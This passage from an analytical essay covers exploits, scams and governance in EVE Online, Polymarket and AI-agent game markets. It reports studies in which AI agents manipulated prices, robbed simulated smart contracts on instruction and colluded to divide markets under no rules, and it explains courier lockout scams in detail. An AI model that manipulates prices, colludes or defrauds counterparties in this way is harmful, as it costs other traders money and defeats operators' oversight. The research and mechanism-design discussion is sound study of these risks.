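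A penalty that only returns cheats to where they started is a weak deterrent. If a scheme gains *g* and the operator catches it with probability *q*, the expected profit is (1 − *q*)*g*, which is positive unless detection is certain. A fine would fix this, but it would also discourage players from confessing. An operator could get around that by fining players who exploit a flaw and paying well for reports from those who have not.

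### Goods from nothing

The loyalty-point formula worked as designed but used a false price. In a duplication bug, the software creates goods or money that nobody has produced. In December 2008 CCP discovered one in the starbase reactors that players used to process minerals from moons. CCP Lilith (2009) explains in *War makes thieves and peace hangs them* that, to save time, the software skipped any reactor with no supplies connected. If a player disconnected a running reactor, its record continued to show that it had just produced something, so the storage silo received another hour's output every hour without the reactor using any supplies.

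Seven corporations were running 232 of these reactors. CCP estimated that the bug had earned players between 6 and 12 trillion ISK over the years, and three corporations took most of it. Prices of the duplicated materials fell during 2008 and jumped when the news came out. The price of the Deimos, a cruiser that requires them, rose from about 85 million ISK to 95 million. The effect on the whole economy was small, at no more than about 0.7 percent of a year's trade.

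Players had reported the bug twice in 2005 and once in 2007, but staff treated each report as an isolated fault. Market totals did not reveal the bug because demand for the materials was growing anyway. Once CCP understood the bug, it could list every reactor that had output but no supplies. A check like this would not have caught the loyalty-point scheme, because its sales and explosions were real.

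CCP destroyed the starbases, permanently banned everyone directly involved, and began monitoring individual items for unusual trading. It banned 134 accounts in all. Its rules already required permanent bans for duplication, and two of the corporations had been selling the proceeds for real money. The gains were similar to those in 2012, so their size alone does not explain the contrast between the two cases.

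RuneScape players use up runes to cast spells. PC Gamer's *RuneScape initiates emergency patch rollback for the most ironic reason possible* reports that in April 2026 an update enlarged the pouches that hold runes and accidentally filled them, in some cases with more than a trillion runes. Jagex returned the entire game to its state before the update. It called this a last resort, but said players could each duplicate billions of runes and the bug was spreading too fast for any other response.

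Jagex later said that players had lost a couple of hours of play in the rollback, and most of those commenting on Reddit accepted it. The loss was small because Jagex acted within hours. To undo three years of duplication this way, CCP would have had to erase three years of everyone else's work too.

### Bets on the price of Bitcoin

Manipulators have also moved reference prices to make money they could keep. In February 2026 Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events, introduced a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute period at or above its starting price. Someone who holds many of these contracts can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push the price up to that level. They may lose a little money on the Bitcoin, but the contracts pay them more than they lose.

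In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) looked for such purchases on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After the contract opened, the imbalance between buying and selling in the final ten seconds rose by about 50 percent. When the bet had been close to even, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds. A lasting change would have suggested that the buyers knew something about Bitcoin's value.

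The researchers then picked out the 10 percent of periods with the most unusual late orders, about 1,600. These fell disproportionately at night and on weekends, when fewer people trade and a given sum moves the price further. When late orders went against a side with at least a 90 percent chance of winning, that side lost 34 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent in other periods. Manipulation may not explain all of that gap, since real news can cause both a burst of orders and an upset.

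Just 821 of about 243,000 wallets, the accounts that hold users' money, made $8.2 million in those periods and roughly broke even the rest of the time. Ordinary bettors lost $7.6 million. Dai and colleagues identified these wallets by their profits, so some of the owners may have been lucky rather than dishonest.

Polymarket's later changes are better evidence. From 7 August 2026 it settled the contract on an average price instead of a single reading, and a week later it lengthened the averaging period to 60 seconds. Pushing the price in the last ten seconds then had only a sixth as much effect on the settlement price. In the 79 days before the change, the 921 wallets picked out by the researchers' method made $7.4 million. Over the next 79 days, they made $8,000. Wallets chosen for past profits usually earn less afterwards, but not 99.9 percent less. Late orders against the favourite also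 stopped changing the results.

A longer contract also seems to help. Before August, Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract used the same kind of single reading, but late order flow rose by only about 7 percent and the price did not reverse afterwards. Bitcoin has more time to move away from its starting price in fifteen minutes, so a small push decides the bet less often.

CCP's three-month price average did not protect it because the five players in EVE chose an item with almost no honest sales. Many people trade Bitcoin every minute, so a sixty-second average was enough for Polymarket.

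### What AI agents have done

A wallet's records do not show whether a person or an AI agent controls it, so the Polymarket case provides little evidence about AI. Experiments provide more direct evidence, but their results are mixed.

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained a trading program solely to make a profit. It had to start and finish with no holdings, so it could make money only through its own effect on the price. This was possible in the simulated market because small trades moved the price almost as much as large ones. When prices were moderately volatile, the program found profitable manipulation without being given a model of the market. When prices were very volatile, neither the program nor a conventional method given the correct model found it. The program was not a language model and had no concept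 that manipulation might be wrong.

Language models given ordinary trading jobs have behaved better. In *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 traded in 1,680 simulated sessions. Their job was either to buy a fixed quantity cheaply or to offer continuously to buy and sell. The surveillance rules covered several patterns, including large orders cancelled after misleading other traders, but the only alerts were for trades in which a model bought from itself. With no controls and no reminder about conduct, Sonnet bought from itself in 10 of 30 sessions of the continuous-offer job.

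These self-trades look accidental, with a new order crossing an earlier one that the model had failed to account for. But they would distort an average price just as the deliberate ones in EVE did. Blocking self-trades removed every alert. The full set of controls also reduced Sonnet's two-way trading by about 15 percent, mostly because of a separate limit on how many prices it could quote at once.

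When asked to design a manipulation strategy that would escape detection, Sonnet refused in all 240 rounds, though simple search programs found order patterns that escaped the detection rules. Neither trading job included a payment tied to a reference price, which was the incentive for manipulation in EVE.

AI agents change their behaviour when they can read a payment rule. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) simulated 500 taxi drivers in Manhattan, each an AI agent trying to maximise its own income. When the agents could see the platform's rules on pay and dispatch, they declined about 25 percent of its paid offers to move to another area, compared with about 80 percent when they couldn't. This reduced the platform's profit by 3.7 percent when it sent drivers to places where passengers had just gone unserved, but had no such effect when it used forecasts of demand.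 The agents did not feed the platform false information, so this is evidence only that they can understand a formula and act on it.

Other AI traders might correct a manipulated price. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market in which replacing random traders with language models brought the price closer to the asset's fair value. That helps where anyone can trade at the manipulated price, but it would have done little in EVE, where the manipulated price was an average of past sales that the manipulators had made to themselves.

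Agents have done much more damage when researchers ordered them to attack. In 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested ten models on simulated copies of 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and pay out money on a blockchain) that thieves had already robbed. Between them, the models robbed 207 of the copies. Three models took a simulated $4.6 million from contracts whose originals were robbed after the models' training data ended. Two models also found a new flaw in another contract. The flaw gave users extra tokens for nothing, much like EVE's disconnected reactors.

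Price manipulation was harder for AI agents than exploiting ordinary bugs. In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, Park and Gleason gave an agent running on GPT-5.4 twenty past cases in which attackers had profited from a manipulated price. The agent always identified the weak point, but without help it made a profit in only 10 percent of cases. With guidance drawn from those same cases, it succeeded in 70 percent. Stronger models have appeared since, so these rates probably understate what agents can do now.

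### Rules for markets that pay by reference price

The condition *v* × *k* × *P* > *c* predicts where AI agents will manipulate prices. If a market pays agents according to a price that they can move cheaply, agents told to maximise profit by any means should find the opportunity. Most of the losses should come from rarely traded items and quiet hours. There is only weak evidence that agents with ordinary instructions will do the same, so at first most manipulation should come from owners who ask for it or who train a program on profit alone.

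An experiment could test this prediction with two copies of a market that awards loyalty points. In the first, points would depend on the average of recent sale prices, and in the second, on a fixed price list. The same agents would read the rules in both, and each owner would have several accounts. The prediction fails if sales between an owner's accounts at inflated prices are no more common in the first market, where they affect the points, than in the second.

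EVE and Polymarket also suggest how to design such payments. A marketplace should use a reference price only for goods with many sales between unrelated owners, and a fixed value for everything else. Averaging over a longer period helps when those sales exist, but people can exploit an average that is too long. If an item's real price halves, the average overstates its value for months, and anyone can buy it cheaply and claim the higher payment.

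Caps protect against mistakes in the formula. If a payment can never exceed half of what the owner provably paid an unrelated seller, owners always lose money by destroying their own goods. A cap on each owner's total payments also limits the loss from unforeseen flaws. This cap has to cover all of an owner's orders and accounts together. Nandi and colleagues point out that a check on single orders may reject an order for 60 units but accept six orders for 10 units each.

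A delay gives the operator time to notice a jump in prices before anyone can spend the proceeds. If CCP had held new loyalty points for thirty days, the five players could not have spent any during their two weeks, though honest players would have had to wait too. Delays matter most where payments are final. CCP could confiscate points because it controlled every account, but a marketplace that pays in cryptocurrency usually can't get its money back.

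## Escrow, collateral and reputation

When nobody will return lost money, traders have to protect themselves before they hand it over. EVE players did this well enough to trade ships and cargo worth billions of ISK with strangers. They relied on software that exchanged goods and money simultaneously, on deposits that dishonest couriers would forfeit, and on a few trusted people who would lose more by ruining their reputations than they could gain by stealing.

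### Swapping goods and money at once

On EVE's market, the software exchanges the buyer's money for the seller's goods in a single step, so neither side has to go first. Players can sell things the market doesn't handle, such as a fully equipped ship, through a contract that works the same way. The seller cannot alter a contract after posting it. EVE University, a player-run school, calls contracts "rock solid" in its guide to scams, because both sides pay and receive exactly what the terms specify.

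Swindlers therefore manipulate what the buyer expects from the trade. *Risk = ISK* described contracts that did not match the seller's advertisement, but a buyer can lose money even on an accurate one. A player explained how in the forum thread *Questions regarding Contracts?* (Lithic Auduin, 2013). The scammer posts a market order to buy an item at 200 ISK each, with a minimum quantity of 30, and then offers 27 of them by contract at 100 ISK each. The victim buys all 27, expecting to double their money, and finds that the market order will not accept fewer than 30. The software guarantees the contract purchase but not the resale, which was the victim's only reason to buy.

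Software can also swap only what it can hold at that moment. It cannot exchange money for a journey that has not happened yet.

### Collateral for couriers

Players who want goods moved post a courier contract and set a reward and the collateral required. When a courier accepts, the game holds the collateral in escrow, where neither side can touch it until the job ends. A courier who delivers on time gets it back along with the reward. If the courier opens the package, loses it or misses the deadline, the shipper gets the collateral.

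Let *R* be the reward, *K* the collateral and *V* what the goods would fetch. A courier who delivers ends up with *R* + *K*, and one who steals the goods ends up with *V*. Ignoring the cost of the trip, delivery pays better when

*R* + *K* > *V*

Suppose a courier is offered 5 million ISK to deliver cargo worth 1 billion. If the collateral is 900 million, the courier gets 905 million back by delivering, but keeps cargo worth 1 billion by stealing. If the collateral is 1.1 billion, stealing leaves the courier 105 million worse off than delivering. Most of the traders that one EveNews24 writer had worked with set collateral at 110 to 115 percent of the cargo's value.

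But the shipper has a choice too. After a successful delivery, the shipper has goods worth *V* and has paid *R*. After a failed one, the shipper has lost the goods but keeps *R* and collects *K*. The shipper therefore does better from a failed delivery when *K* > *V* − *R*. This is the same condition that keeps the courier honest, so any collateral large enough to do that also gives the shipper a reason to hope the delivery fails.

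Honest trade survives this because goods are usually worth more to the shipper at the destination than to a thief. Otherwise there would be little point in moving them. If a thief could sell the cargo for 1 billion ISK and the shipper could sell it at the destination for 1.2 billion, then with collateral of 1.1 billion both want the delivery to succeed. A dishonest shipper can instead pack junk and profit when the delivery fails. With 1 billion ISK of collateral on a cargo worth 1 million, a failed delivery earns the shipper 999 million.

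### Shippers who made delivery impossible

The players answering Lithic Auduin knew several ways to make a courier fail. Accomplices could ambush the ship. The package could be slightly too large for any freighter, which a careless courier would notice only after accepting. Or the shipper could set the destination to a station they controlled and refuse the courier permission to dock. EveNews24's *incoming nerf to eve scamming* (2018) reports that owners could change permissions so fast that even careful couriers who checked in advance found themselves shut out on arrival.

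CCP closed this gap on 11 September 2018 by letting pilots deposit cargo in player-owned stations without docking (CCP Falcon, 2018, *Patch Notes For September 2018 Release*).

The loophole reopened when stations began to need a part called a quantum core, because the deposit did not work at a station without one. In *Courier Scams Are Back*, a player who had fallen for the trick explained how to run it at scale. The scammer buys a small station for less than 400 million ISK, leaves out the core, and lets couriers dock until one of them accepts a contract. The player had also written a program that alerted the station's owner when a courier accepted, so that the owner could lock the courier out in time. The player claimed more than 10 billion ISK in profit. A courier in another thread, *Hanger Offline, Courier Contract Failures*, lost 3.2 billion ISK in a day.

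Couriers looked up a shipper's past contracts and shared a list of suspect stations. Those who could afford mercenaries could hire them to destroy the station, which moved the delivery point and let the courier finish the job. The big hauling companies mostly avoided the problem by delivering only to computer-run stations and a few famous trading posts, as a player explained in *Hauling scam*. This policy was hard on honest newcomers. In *Courier Scamming and Onlining*, a player complained that unknown owners could not enter markets because nobody would risk hauling to their stations.

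### Attacks that cost both sides money

Couriers also face ambushes in EVE's safest systems. Players call these attacks suicide ganking because the police always destroy the attackers. *Evil social institutions* (Mildenberger, 2013) uses suicide ganking to study rules that openly permit behaviour that leaves both sides poorer. CCP gave Mildenberger server logs of nearly everything 390,000 players did in January 2011.

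The logs recorded 616 suicide ganks, with an average of four attackers per victim. Even after counting their loot, the attackers lost 11.7 billion ISK in total, or about 5 million each per attack. They could have earned 20 to 40 million an hour by mining or trading. Victims lost an average of €13 in ships and cargo, about 250 million ISK at that month's rate. Mildenberger put the damage to the whole economy at 222 billion ISK, or 0.05 percent of the money supply, although his averages add up to only about 170 billion. The attackers didn't recover their losses later, and their wealth grew more slowly than the average player's.

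CCP strengthened the police in 2003, stiffened the penalties in 2008 and cut the attackers' insurance payouts in 2010, but it never made the attacks impossible, although it could have done so just by changing the software. Mildenberger argues that the company follows its players, who can always leave for another game, and that many of them want the danger. Even many peaceful traders objected only to rules that favoured the attackers. Guðmundsson, CCP's economist, told him that people might rage on the forums "but they don't quit".

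This explanation weakens the case for calling the rule evil. Mildenberger counted only material losses, and a player may think an exciting evening is worth 5 million ISK (about 26 euro cents). An AI agent told to maximise profit has no such reason to attack at a loss, but it might still attack a courier carrying its own contract. The average gank cost the whole group about 19 million ISK, and a shipper who arranged one could collect a billion ISK in collateral.

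### The man who held the money

CCP introduced supercapitals, EVE Online's largest warships, in 2005. They were too big to dock at any station, so they could not be sold through the market. The seller had to leave the ship floating in open space for the buyer to board, so one of them had to trust the other. PC Gamer's *Meet the most honest man in EVE Online* describes how a player called Chribba acted as a middleman. He took the buyer's money, waited until the buyer had boarded the ship and reached safety, and then paid the seller. He charged 300 to 500 million ISK and handled about 4,000 trades.

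In Engadget's *EVE Online Community Spotlight* (2008), Chribba said he also helped players buy whole corporations, checking the assets and holding the money while one chief executive replaced the other. He turned customers away if an ordinary contract would do. Buyers and sellers had to trust him but not each other, which let him serve known scammers, whose ruined reputations left them no other way to buy such ships.

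What kept him honest? A broker who steals a payment of *S* gives up a fee *f* on each of the *N* trades still to come, so honesty pays when

*N* × *f* > *S*

A titan, the largest supercapital, cost around 100 billion ISK. At a fee of 400 million ISK per trade, stealing the payment for one titan would have brought Chribba as much as 250 honest trades. If his fee stayed between 300 and 500 million, he earned 1.2 to 2 trillion ISK from 4,000 trades, about as much as The Judge took from Circle of Two. Chribba told Mein-MMO in *We asked the most honest player of EVE Online* that honesty had earned him more than scamming ever could.

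By the same calculation, a selfish broker should steal the last payment before the business ends. In 2016 CCP added stations big enough for supercapitals to dock in, and the need for brokers disappeared almost immediately. Chribba retired with his reputation intact. He told PC Gamer that being a bad person did not appeal to him even in a game, but his customers could not have verified that beforehand.

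An honest broker can still pay out too early. In one of Chribba's first trades, the seller of a 20-billion-ISK supercarrier was the Guiding Hand Social Club, the group that had robbed Ubiqua Seraph. The group had drained the ship's energy so that it could not jump away. The buyer boarded and then dropped offline. Chribba could not tell whether the buyer had escaped, but the seller pressed him for the money and he paid. When the buyer reappeared, the pilots of four ships trapped the supercarrier and demanded a ransom.

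Some sales were still awkward after 2016, including sales of the new stations. In *How to buy fitted Astrahus in WH?*, a player who had sold two remote bases suggested splitting the 3 billion ISK price into three payments, each for a different part of the property. A dishonest seller could then take only about a third of the price before the buyer stopped paying.

### Reputation attached to an old name

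The buyer in that thread had been searching for Chribba under the wrong spelling, and an impostor could have been using a similar name. CCP bans impersonation, according to EVE University, and reverses fraud in official character sales, but it does not intervene in most other scams. Both exceptions protect the identities that traders rely on. But because players can sell characters, an old and respected name may have a new owner.

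A good reputation can reassure customers about things that no contract specifies, such as whether a courier will hurry. One player who answered Lithic Auduin recommended Red Frog, a hauling-only corporation, for its fixed fees and its record of finishing jobs. Collateral protected Red Frog's customers against theft, and the corporation's reputation gave them some assurance that their cargo would arrive. However, a reputation protects only sums smaller than the reputation is worth, as EBANK's depositors learned when Ricdic stole from the bank.

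### Freight rules in a game for AI agents

SpaceMolt, the game world played by AI agents, builds courier reputation into its software. SpaceMolt's *Packages & Logistics Guide* describes the rules after a series of changes in November 2026. The shipper seals the goods in a package and pays the reward in advance. The game releases the package when a carrier accepts the job but holds the reward until the job ends, so the carrier knows the money exists. Carriers deposit no collateral, but they owe a debt if they fail, and their record limits what they can carry.

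| Carrier tier | Deliveries needed | Total value delivered (credits) | Most valuable package (credits) | Contracts at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probationary | 0 | 0 | 25,000 | 2 |
| Licensed | 5 | 250 | 50,000 | 4 |
| Trusted | 20 | 250,000 | 500,000 | 8 |
| Prime | 50 | 2,000,000 | No limit | No limit |

The tiers limit the losses that strangers with nothing to lose can cause, because a new carrier can hold at most 50,000 credits of other people's goods. Carrying one's own packages earns no standing, but the guide defines this as work for oneself or one's own faction and does not mention two characters with the same owner. If deliveries between such characters count, an owner could send a package back and forth between neighbouring stations for a fee of 25 to 30 credits a trip and reach the Trusted tier for about 600 credits. SpaceMolt can apparently recognise characters with the same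 owner, since in October it stopped counting trades between them in its station price estimates, according to its *Patch Notes* (2026).

The trick that cost EVE's couriers so much should not work here, because an accepted contract lets the carrier dock at both ends unless something like a bounty or a fight prevents it. The carrier can also deliver the package when the recipient's storage is full.

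Insurance covers the shipper's loss. The game insures only goods with at least three recent sales and enough trading volume, which makes it harder to insure junk at an invented price. A carrier that fails to deliver owes 500 credits on an uninsured package and at least 110 percent of the covered value on an insured one, and it cannot accept more freight until it pays the debt. The carrier stays liable even if pirates destroy the ship or somebody else ends up with the package, so arranging a fake robbery would not cancel the debt. A carrier can deliver up to eight hours late for a modest fee and keep its standing.

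Two updates tightened these rules. From 22 November, a shipper kept a claim on a sealed package after the carrier defaulted, and could take it back from storage at any station where it turned up. If insurance had already paid out, the shipper had to repay the money, so no one could keep both the package and the payout. From 26 November, if anyone else opened such a package, the original carrier owed its full value.

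The second update also made a bad record last longer. Each failure now lowers a carrier by one tier, and regaining that tier takes ten on-time deliveries. A carrier that fails three times within 24 hours cannot take new contracts for 12 hours. Together with the limit on simultaneous contracts, this stops a dishonest or malfunctioning agent from ruining dozens of shipments in a row. Shippers can block particular carriers or refuse any with too many failures in the past week. Blocking a faction also blocks its members, so they cannot avoid the block by hauling under their own names.

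SpaceMolt's patch notes don't include a reason for the changes. Agents that miss deadlines or lose their ships cause the same trouble as thieves, so the rules are not evidence that agents were stealing freight.

They do leave an opening for theft. According to the guide, a carrier that opens an uninsured package during the contract owes 500 credits, while one that opens it after a default owes the full value. The freight debts also work mainly by shutting the carrier out of future jobs, which does little to deter an owner who can start again with a new account.

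### Which trades AI agents can make without trust

AI agents should be able to trade safely with strangers when software can hold both sides' property, check it and swap it in one step. Software can do this for digital currencies, domain names and prepaid computing credits. Brokers for such goods should lose their business, as Chribba did, once a marketplace offers direct swaps. The remaining losses should come mostly from agents that misread an offer or counted on a second trade that never happened.

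Collateral can cover work that takes time if software can confirm the result and neither side can block it. Suppose an agent puts down a deposit and agrees to upload a dataset by Friday to a server the buyer controls. The buyer can close the server on Thursday and claim the deposit. EVE's scammers needed a program to tell them when a courier had accepted a contract, whereas an AI buyer could watch thousands of contracts by itself. Such lockouts should be common among agents told to maximise profit by any means, wherever the deposit is worth more than the work.

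Running two copies of a courier market would test this. Shippers could change access to the destination after a courier accepts in the first market, but not in the second. More deliveries should fail in the first, and the gap should widen as collateral rises relative to the cargo's value. If it does not, either deliveries are failing for other reasons or shippers are passing up an easy profit.

Agents will still need a trusted party when somebody has to judge quality, as with legal advice or a software repair, when a buyer takes over a whole business that may have hidden debts, and when a loan is not fully backed by collateral. EVE Frontier's *Emergent Economic Behaviors*, part of the white paper for a newer game from EVE's developer, presents smart contracts as a way to enforce agreements that EVE Online could not. A smart contract can seize collateral it already holds, but it cannot make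 a borrower repay money they no longer have.

A third party that holds the money must expect to earn more from future fees than from running off with it. This favours established firms with verified owners over anonymous AI brokers, and it favours releasing large payments in stages. If agents without such a third party lose no more per dollar on unsecured loans and hard-to-judge work than on direct swaps, then trust matters less to them than it did to EVE's players.

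## Elected councils, operators and the enforcement of rules

Escrow and collateral protect traders from each other but not from the operator, which can create goods from nothing, read every record and ban any player. Some EVE players had long suspected CCP employees of using these powers to help themselves and their allies, and in February 2007 one employee confessed to part of what they suspected.

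### The t20 affair

A player called Kugutsumen bribed and tricked his way into alliances' private message boards as a hobby. According to The Escapist, he found evidence of cheating by CCP staff while reading the private messages of Band of Brothers' directors. *"Democracy" in a Virtual World* (Ireland, 2013), an anthropology thesis based on a year of fieldwork in the game, says the messages showed that the alliance knew it had developers among its members, which broke CCP's rules. Kugutsumen published what he found, and CCP banned him.

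In *On Recent Allegations*, published on 9 February, CCP t20 (2007) admitted improperly obtaining six blueprints in June 2006. A blueprint lets its owner manufacture an item, and rare ones can be very profitable. He said he had acted alone and that CCP would take the blueprints back and raffle them. Players also accused him of giving blueprints to his corporation and said the profits had helped Band of Brothers destroy a rival alliance, but he did not admit to either.

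CCP had known about the blueprints since the previous summer, when a routine check of developers' accounts uncovered them. In *The Commitment*, the chief executive, Hilmar Pétursson, writing as CCP Hellmar (2007), explained that the company usually dismissed employees who abused their access but had been more lenient this time. He promised that CCP would dismiss any future offender. He also insisted that developers would go on playing, because they could not understand the game otherwise.

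CCP had already begun building an internal affairs unit in January. In *CCP's Director of Internal Affairs*, CCP Arkanon (2007) introduced himself as the unit's head. He could read all the game's logs, question staff and close their accounts. He had worked on the original investigation and said that it had gone well, but that CCP had no proper procedure for what came next.

The new unit made detection more thorough, but detection had not been the problem. Its director answered to CCP's chief operating officer, and an internal committee reviewed his decisions. When players made new allegations on 25 May 2007, the unit investigated and published its findings four days later (CCP Arkanon, 2007, *IA investigation update*). The investigation may have been honest, but no one outside CCP could check it.

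"A government can't just keep saying, 'We are not corrupt,'" Pétursson said in an interview that Ireland quotes. He proposed a council of elected players who would visit CCP's offices in Iceland and look for signs of corruption.

Raph Koster thought this would not work. He wrote in *Eve democratic?* that corrupt staff do not advertise the gear they have stolen, and that only someone who carefully monitors the logs can catch them. He suspected that flying players to Iceland would mainly make them like the company more. He would have preferred a council whose approval CCP needed before changing the game.

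### How players elect the council

The Council of Stellar Management (CSM), which CCP Games created in 2008, could not inspect the logs or block a change. In *The Council of Stellar Management*, its announcement of the first election, CCP said that the council would have no formal power and would only advise. CCP also said that it had picked the volunteers who served on an earlier council of the same name. Pétur Óskarsson, who designed the new council, argued in its founding document that EVE's society had outgrown its lack of influence over the company that made its laws. He first called the plan a democracy, but later told Game Developer that players were right to object that the word implies power, which the council didn't have.

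The first council had nine members, who served for six months. Today players elect ten members for about a year, and CCP adds two of the candidates who finished in the top twenty. A member who has served three terms must take a year off.

According to EVE University Wiki's *Council of Stellar Management*, each paid account that has been active for at least thirty consecutive days can cast one ballot, so a player with five such accounts has five votes.

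At first, the candidates with the most votes won. This favoured alliances that could tell their members how to vote. Suppose there are 10,000 ballots and ten seats. An alliance splits its 4,000 votes evenly among seven candidates, who get about 571 each. The other voters give 1,500 votes to each of three famous players and spread their remaining 1,500 across 27 others, who get about 56 each. The alliance takes seven seats with 40 percent of the vote.

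In 2013 CCP switched to the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates. A candidate needs a quota of votes to win. With *V* ballots and *s* seats, the usual quota is

*V*/(*s* + 1), rounded down, plus 1

If a candidate gets more than the quota, the surplus passes to those voters' next choices. If nobody reaches the quota, the last-placed candidate drops out and those ballots also pass to the voters' next choices. CCP said the old system wasted votes on candidates who had far too many or too few. In the example, the quota is 910, so the alliance can now count on only four seats, and the other voters can win six if they rank enough of each other's favourites.

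The new method stops an organised minority from winning a majority of the seats, but a bloc whose members vote in large numbers still does well when most players don't vote. Turnout peaked in 2012 at 59,109 ballots, which CCP Games' *CSM 7* gives as 16.63 percent of those eligible. That year The Mittani, GoonSwarm's leader, became the first candidate to pass 10,000 votes, about 17 percent of the ballots but less than 3 percent of eligible accounts. A year earlier, Engadget's *EVE Online's sixth CSM election results are in* (2011) credited organised voting with winning seats for several leaders of territorial alliances.

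Players cast 38,086 ballots in the 2021 election, according to Nosygamer's *Fun facts about CSM 16 election results* (2021). The next election drew only 30,814, according to Imperium News' *CSM 17 Results Announced*. Turnout had recovered by November 2025, when 55 candidates stood and players cast 49,870 ballots, the second-highest total ever, according to CCP Games' *Here's Your CSM 20!* (2025).

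Buying votes is possible but expensive. The quota in the election with 30,814 ballots was 2,661. At about $15 for a month's subscription, winning a seat with new accounts alone would have cost about $40,000.

### What the council could get done

The council had little effect in its first two years. According to *The CSM blogs*, a history that the Fifth Council of Stellar Management wrote for CCP's website, early members collected long lists of requests that vanished into CCP's backlog. One frustrated member begged the company to "USE US!" as a sounding board. After that, CCP consulted the council more often and, with strong encouragement from its members, added a popular feature that lets players line up skills to train.

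In 2010 the council became a "stakeholder", like CCP's marketing or customer support departments, and a CCP employee represented the council at planning meetings. Fourteen of its requests went into the plan for the next expansion. CCP sorted features into those it must, should or could finish before release, and the only council request in the first group was access to old forum posts. Most of the others were small conveniences, such as sorting deliveries by distance.

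The council could not make CCP do anything. Engadget's *EVE Online CSM explains its power and the limits thereof* (2011) describes a letter in which members warned that the company didn't have to talk to them outside the official summits. A later member complained in Imperium News that the only way to get information or give feedback was to build personal relationships with staff. Most members were unwilling to risk those relationships for the council as an institution. Koster had predicted much the same.

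CCP made its bigger concession in 2011, when its customers revolted. That summer it began selling decorative items for real money, including a monocle for $70. An internal newsletter leaked, and players concluded that CCP would soon sell advantages in the game. Pétursson later said they had misread it (MCV, *Eve Online uproar went too far, says company CEO Hilmar Pétursson*). *The Lawless Frontier of Deep Space* (De Zwart and Humphreys, 2014) reports that players cancelled 8 percent of subscriptions. CCP called an emergency meeting with the council, whose members explained why people were leaving. The company then declared that it would not sell advantages in the game.

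The cancellations probably mattered more than the advice. The 2012 turnout figures imply about 355,000 eligible accounts. If CCP had a similar number in 2011, losing 8 percent of them cost it over $400,000 a month. The council still helped, because a company cannot tell from cancellations what to change. De Zwart and Humphreys conclude that the council's real power lay in publicity and its ability to mobilise players.

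### Secrets and removals

Council members learn about changes to the game before other players do, and that knowledge can be worth a lot of ISK. A member who had known about the substitute recipe for technetium in advance could have sold a stockpile for nearly twice the price it fetched after the announcement. Members therefore sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the current rules in CCP Games' *The Council of Stellar Management* forbid them to profit, directly or indirectly, from what they learn. The secrecy also makes it hard for voters to judge their representatives, because members cannot reveal what they argued for in confidential discussions.

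CCP decides whether a member has broken these rules and can dismiss anyone who has. De Zwart and Humphreys report that CCP has expelled members for breaching the agreement. In April 2019 it removed and banned a member known as Brisc Rubal, alleging that he had passed on confidential information that another player used to trade. He denied it, and within weeks CCP withdrew the accusation and lifted the ban. CCP had both made the accusation and ruled on it, and he had no independent body to appeal to.

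The most prominent removal was over public remarks, not secrets. In March 2012, soon after his record vote, The Mittani spoke on a panel at CCP's annual convention. He mocked a player who had written about wanting to die, named him and encouraged the audience to harass him. The Mittani later apologised and offered to resign from the council. CCP banned him from the game for thirty days and excluded him from the council. De Zwart and Humphreys question whether the game's terms of service covered remarks made outside the game. CCP had good reasons to punish him, but the case also shows that a record vote did not protect a member from the operator.

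### Four separate jobs

Enforcing rules involves writing them, detecting breaches, judging the accused and punishing the guilty. In EVE, CCP wrote the rules, with advice from the council after 2008. Its staff detected most breaches because only they could read the logs, although the t20 affair became public only because of a player spy. CCP also judged every case and imposed every punishment. Linden Lab likewise did all four jobs itself when it banned banks in Second Life, but it chose a rule simple enough that it would not have to supervise the banks.

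*A Tale in the Desert*, a game set in ancient Egypt, gave part of this power to players. They could elect a player to an office that allowed its holder to permanently ban up to seven others without the developers' approval. The same player therefore judged and punished. In the discussion under his essay, Koster said he knew of no major abuse in the game. A reader attributed this to the kind of player the game attracted.

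That explanation is plausible. *A Tale in the Desert* has no combat, so players had little to gain by getting rid of each other. In EVE, an alliance leader with seven bans could have removed the enemy's best fleet commanders just before a battle. The cap of seven bans also limits the damage one bad choice can do.

Operators can take such powers back. Ireland describes how the developers of LambdaMOO, an early text-based world, let players govern themselves to a limited extent, later reclaimed control, and kept the voting system as an opinion poll.

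### Written bans and enforced fines

A market for AI agents could give some of these jobs to software with no stake in the outcome. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AI sellers that tend to divide up a market. Two firms each chose how much of two goods to produce. The price of each good was 100 minus half the total quantity. Each firm could make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50, with the costs reversed for its rival.

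If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper good and 27 of the other, and earns about 1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper good and limits output to 60 units, the price rises from about 63 to 70 and each earns 1,800. Dividing the market therefore earns each firm about 356 more a round.

The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three sets of rules. In the first, the firms simply maximised profit. In the second, their prompts also contained a written ban on collusion and market division. In the third, a program checked public market data for signs of market division, such as one firm producing most of the supply of a good. It could warn a firm, fine it or suspend it from the market. Fines were 35, 75 or 100 percent of the firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. A firm could return to good standing by changing its behaviour. A public document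 listed every rule and penalty in advance, and the program could do only what the document allowed.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from 0 (no sign of market division) to 4 (severe division). They compared each run with what competing firms would do at the same costs, so a run did not score higher just because a firm favoured the good it made more cheaply.

| Rules | Average score | Runs with severe division |
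|---|---|---|
| No rules against collusion | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Warnings, fines and suspensions | 1.82 | 5.6% |

Enforcement lowered the average score for all six combinations of models. The written ban had mixed effects, lowering the score for Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raising it for GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. Keppo and colleagues had found that telling GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion brought their prices down almost to cost, so written rules sometimes work very well, but an operator can't rely on them.

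The paper gives a condition for when penalties should deter collusion. If *p* is the probability that the program catches a firm, *S* the penalty and *G* the gain from colluding, a firm does better to obey when

*p* × *S* ≥ *G*

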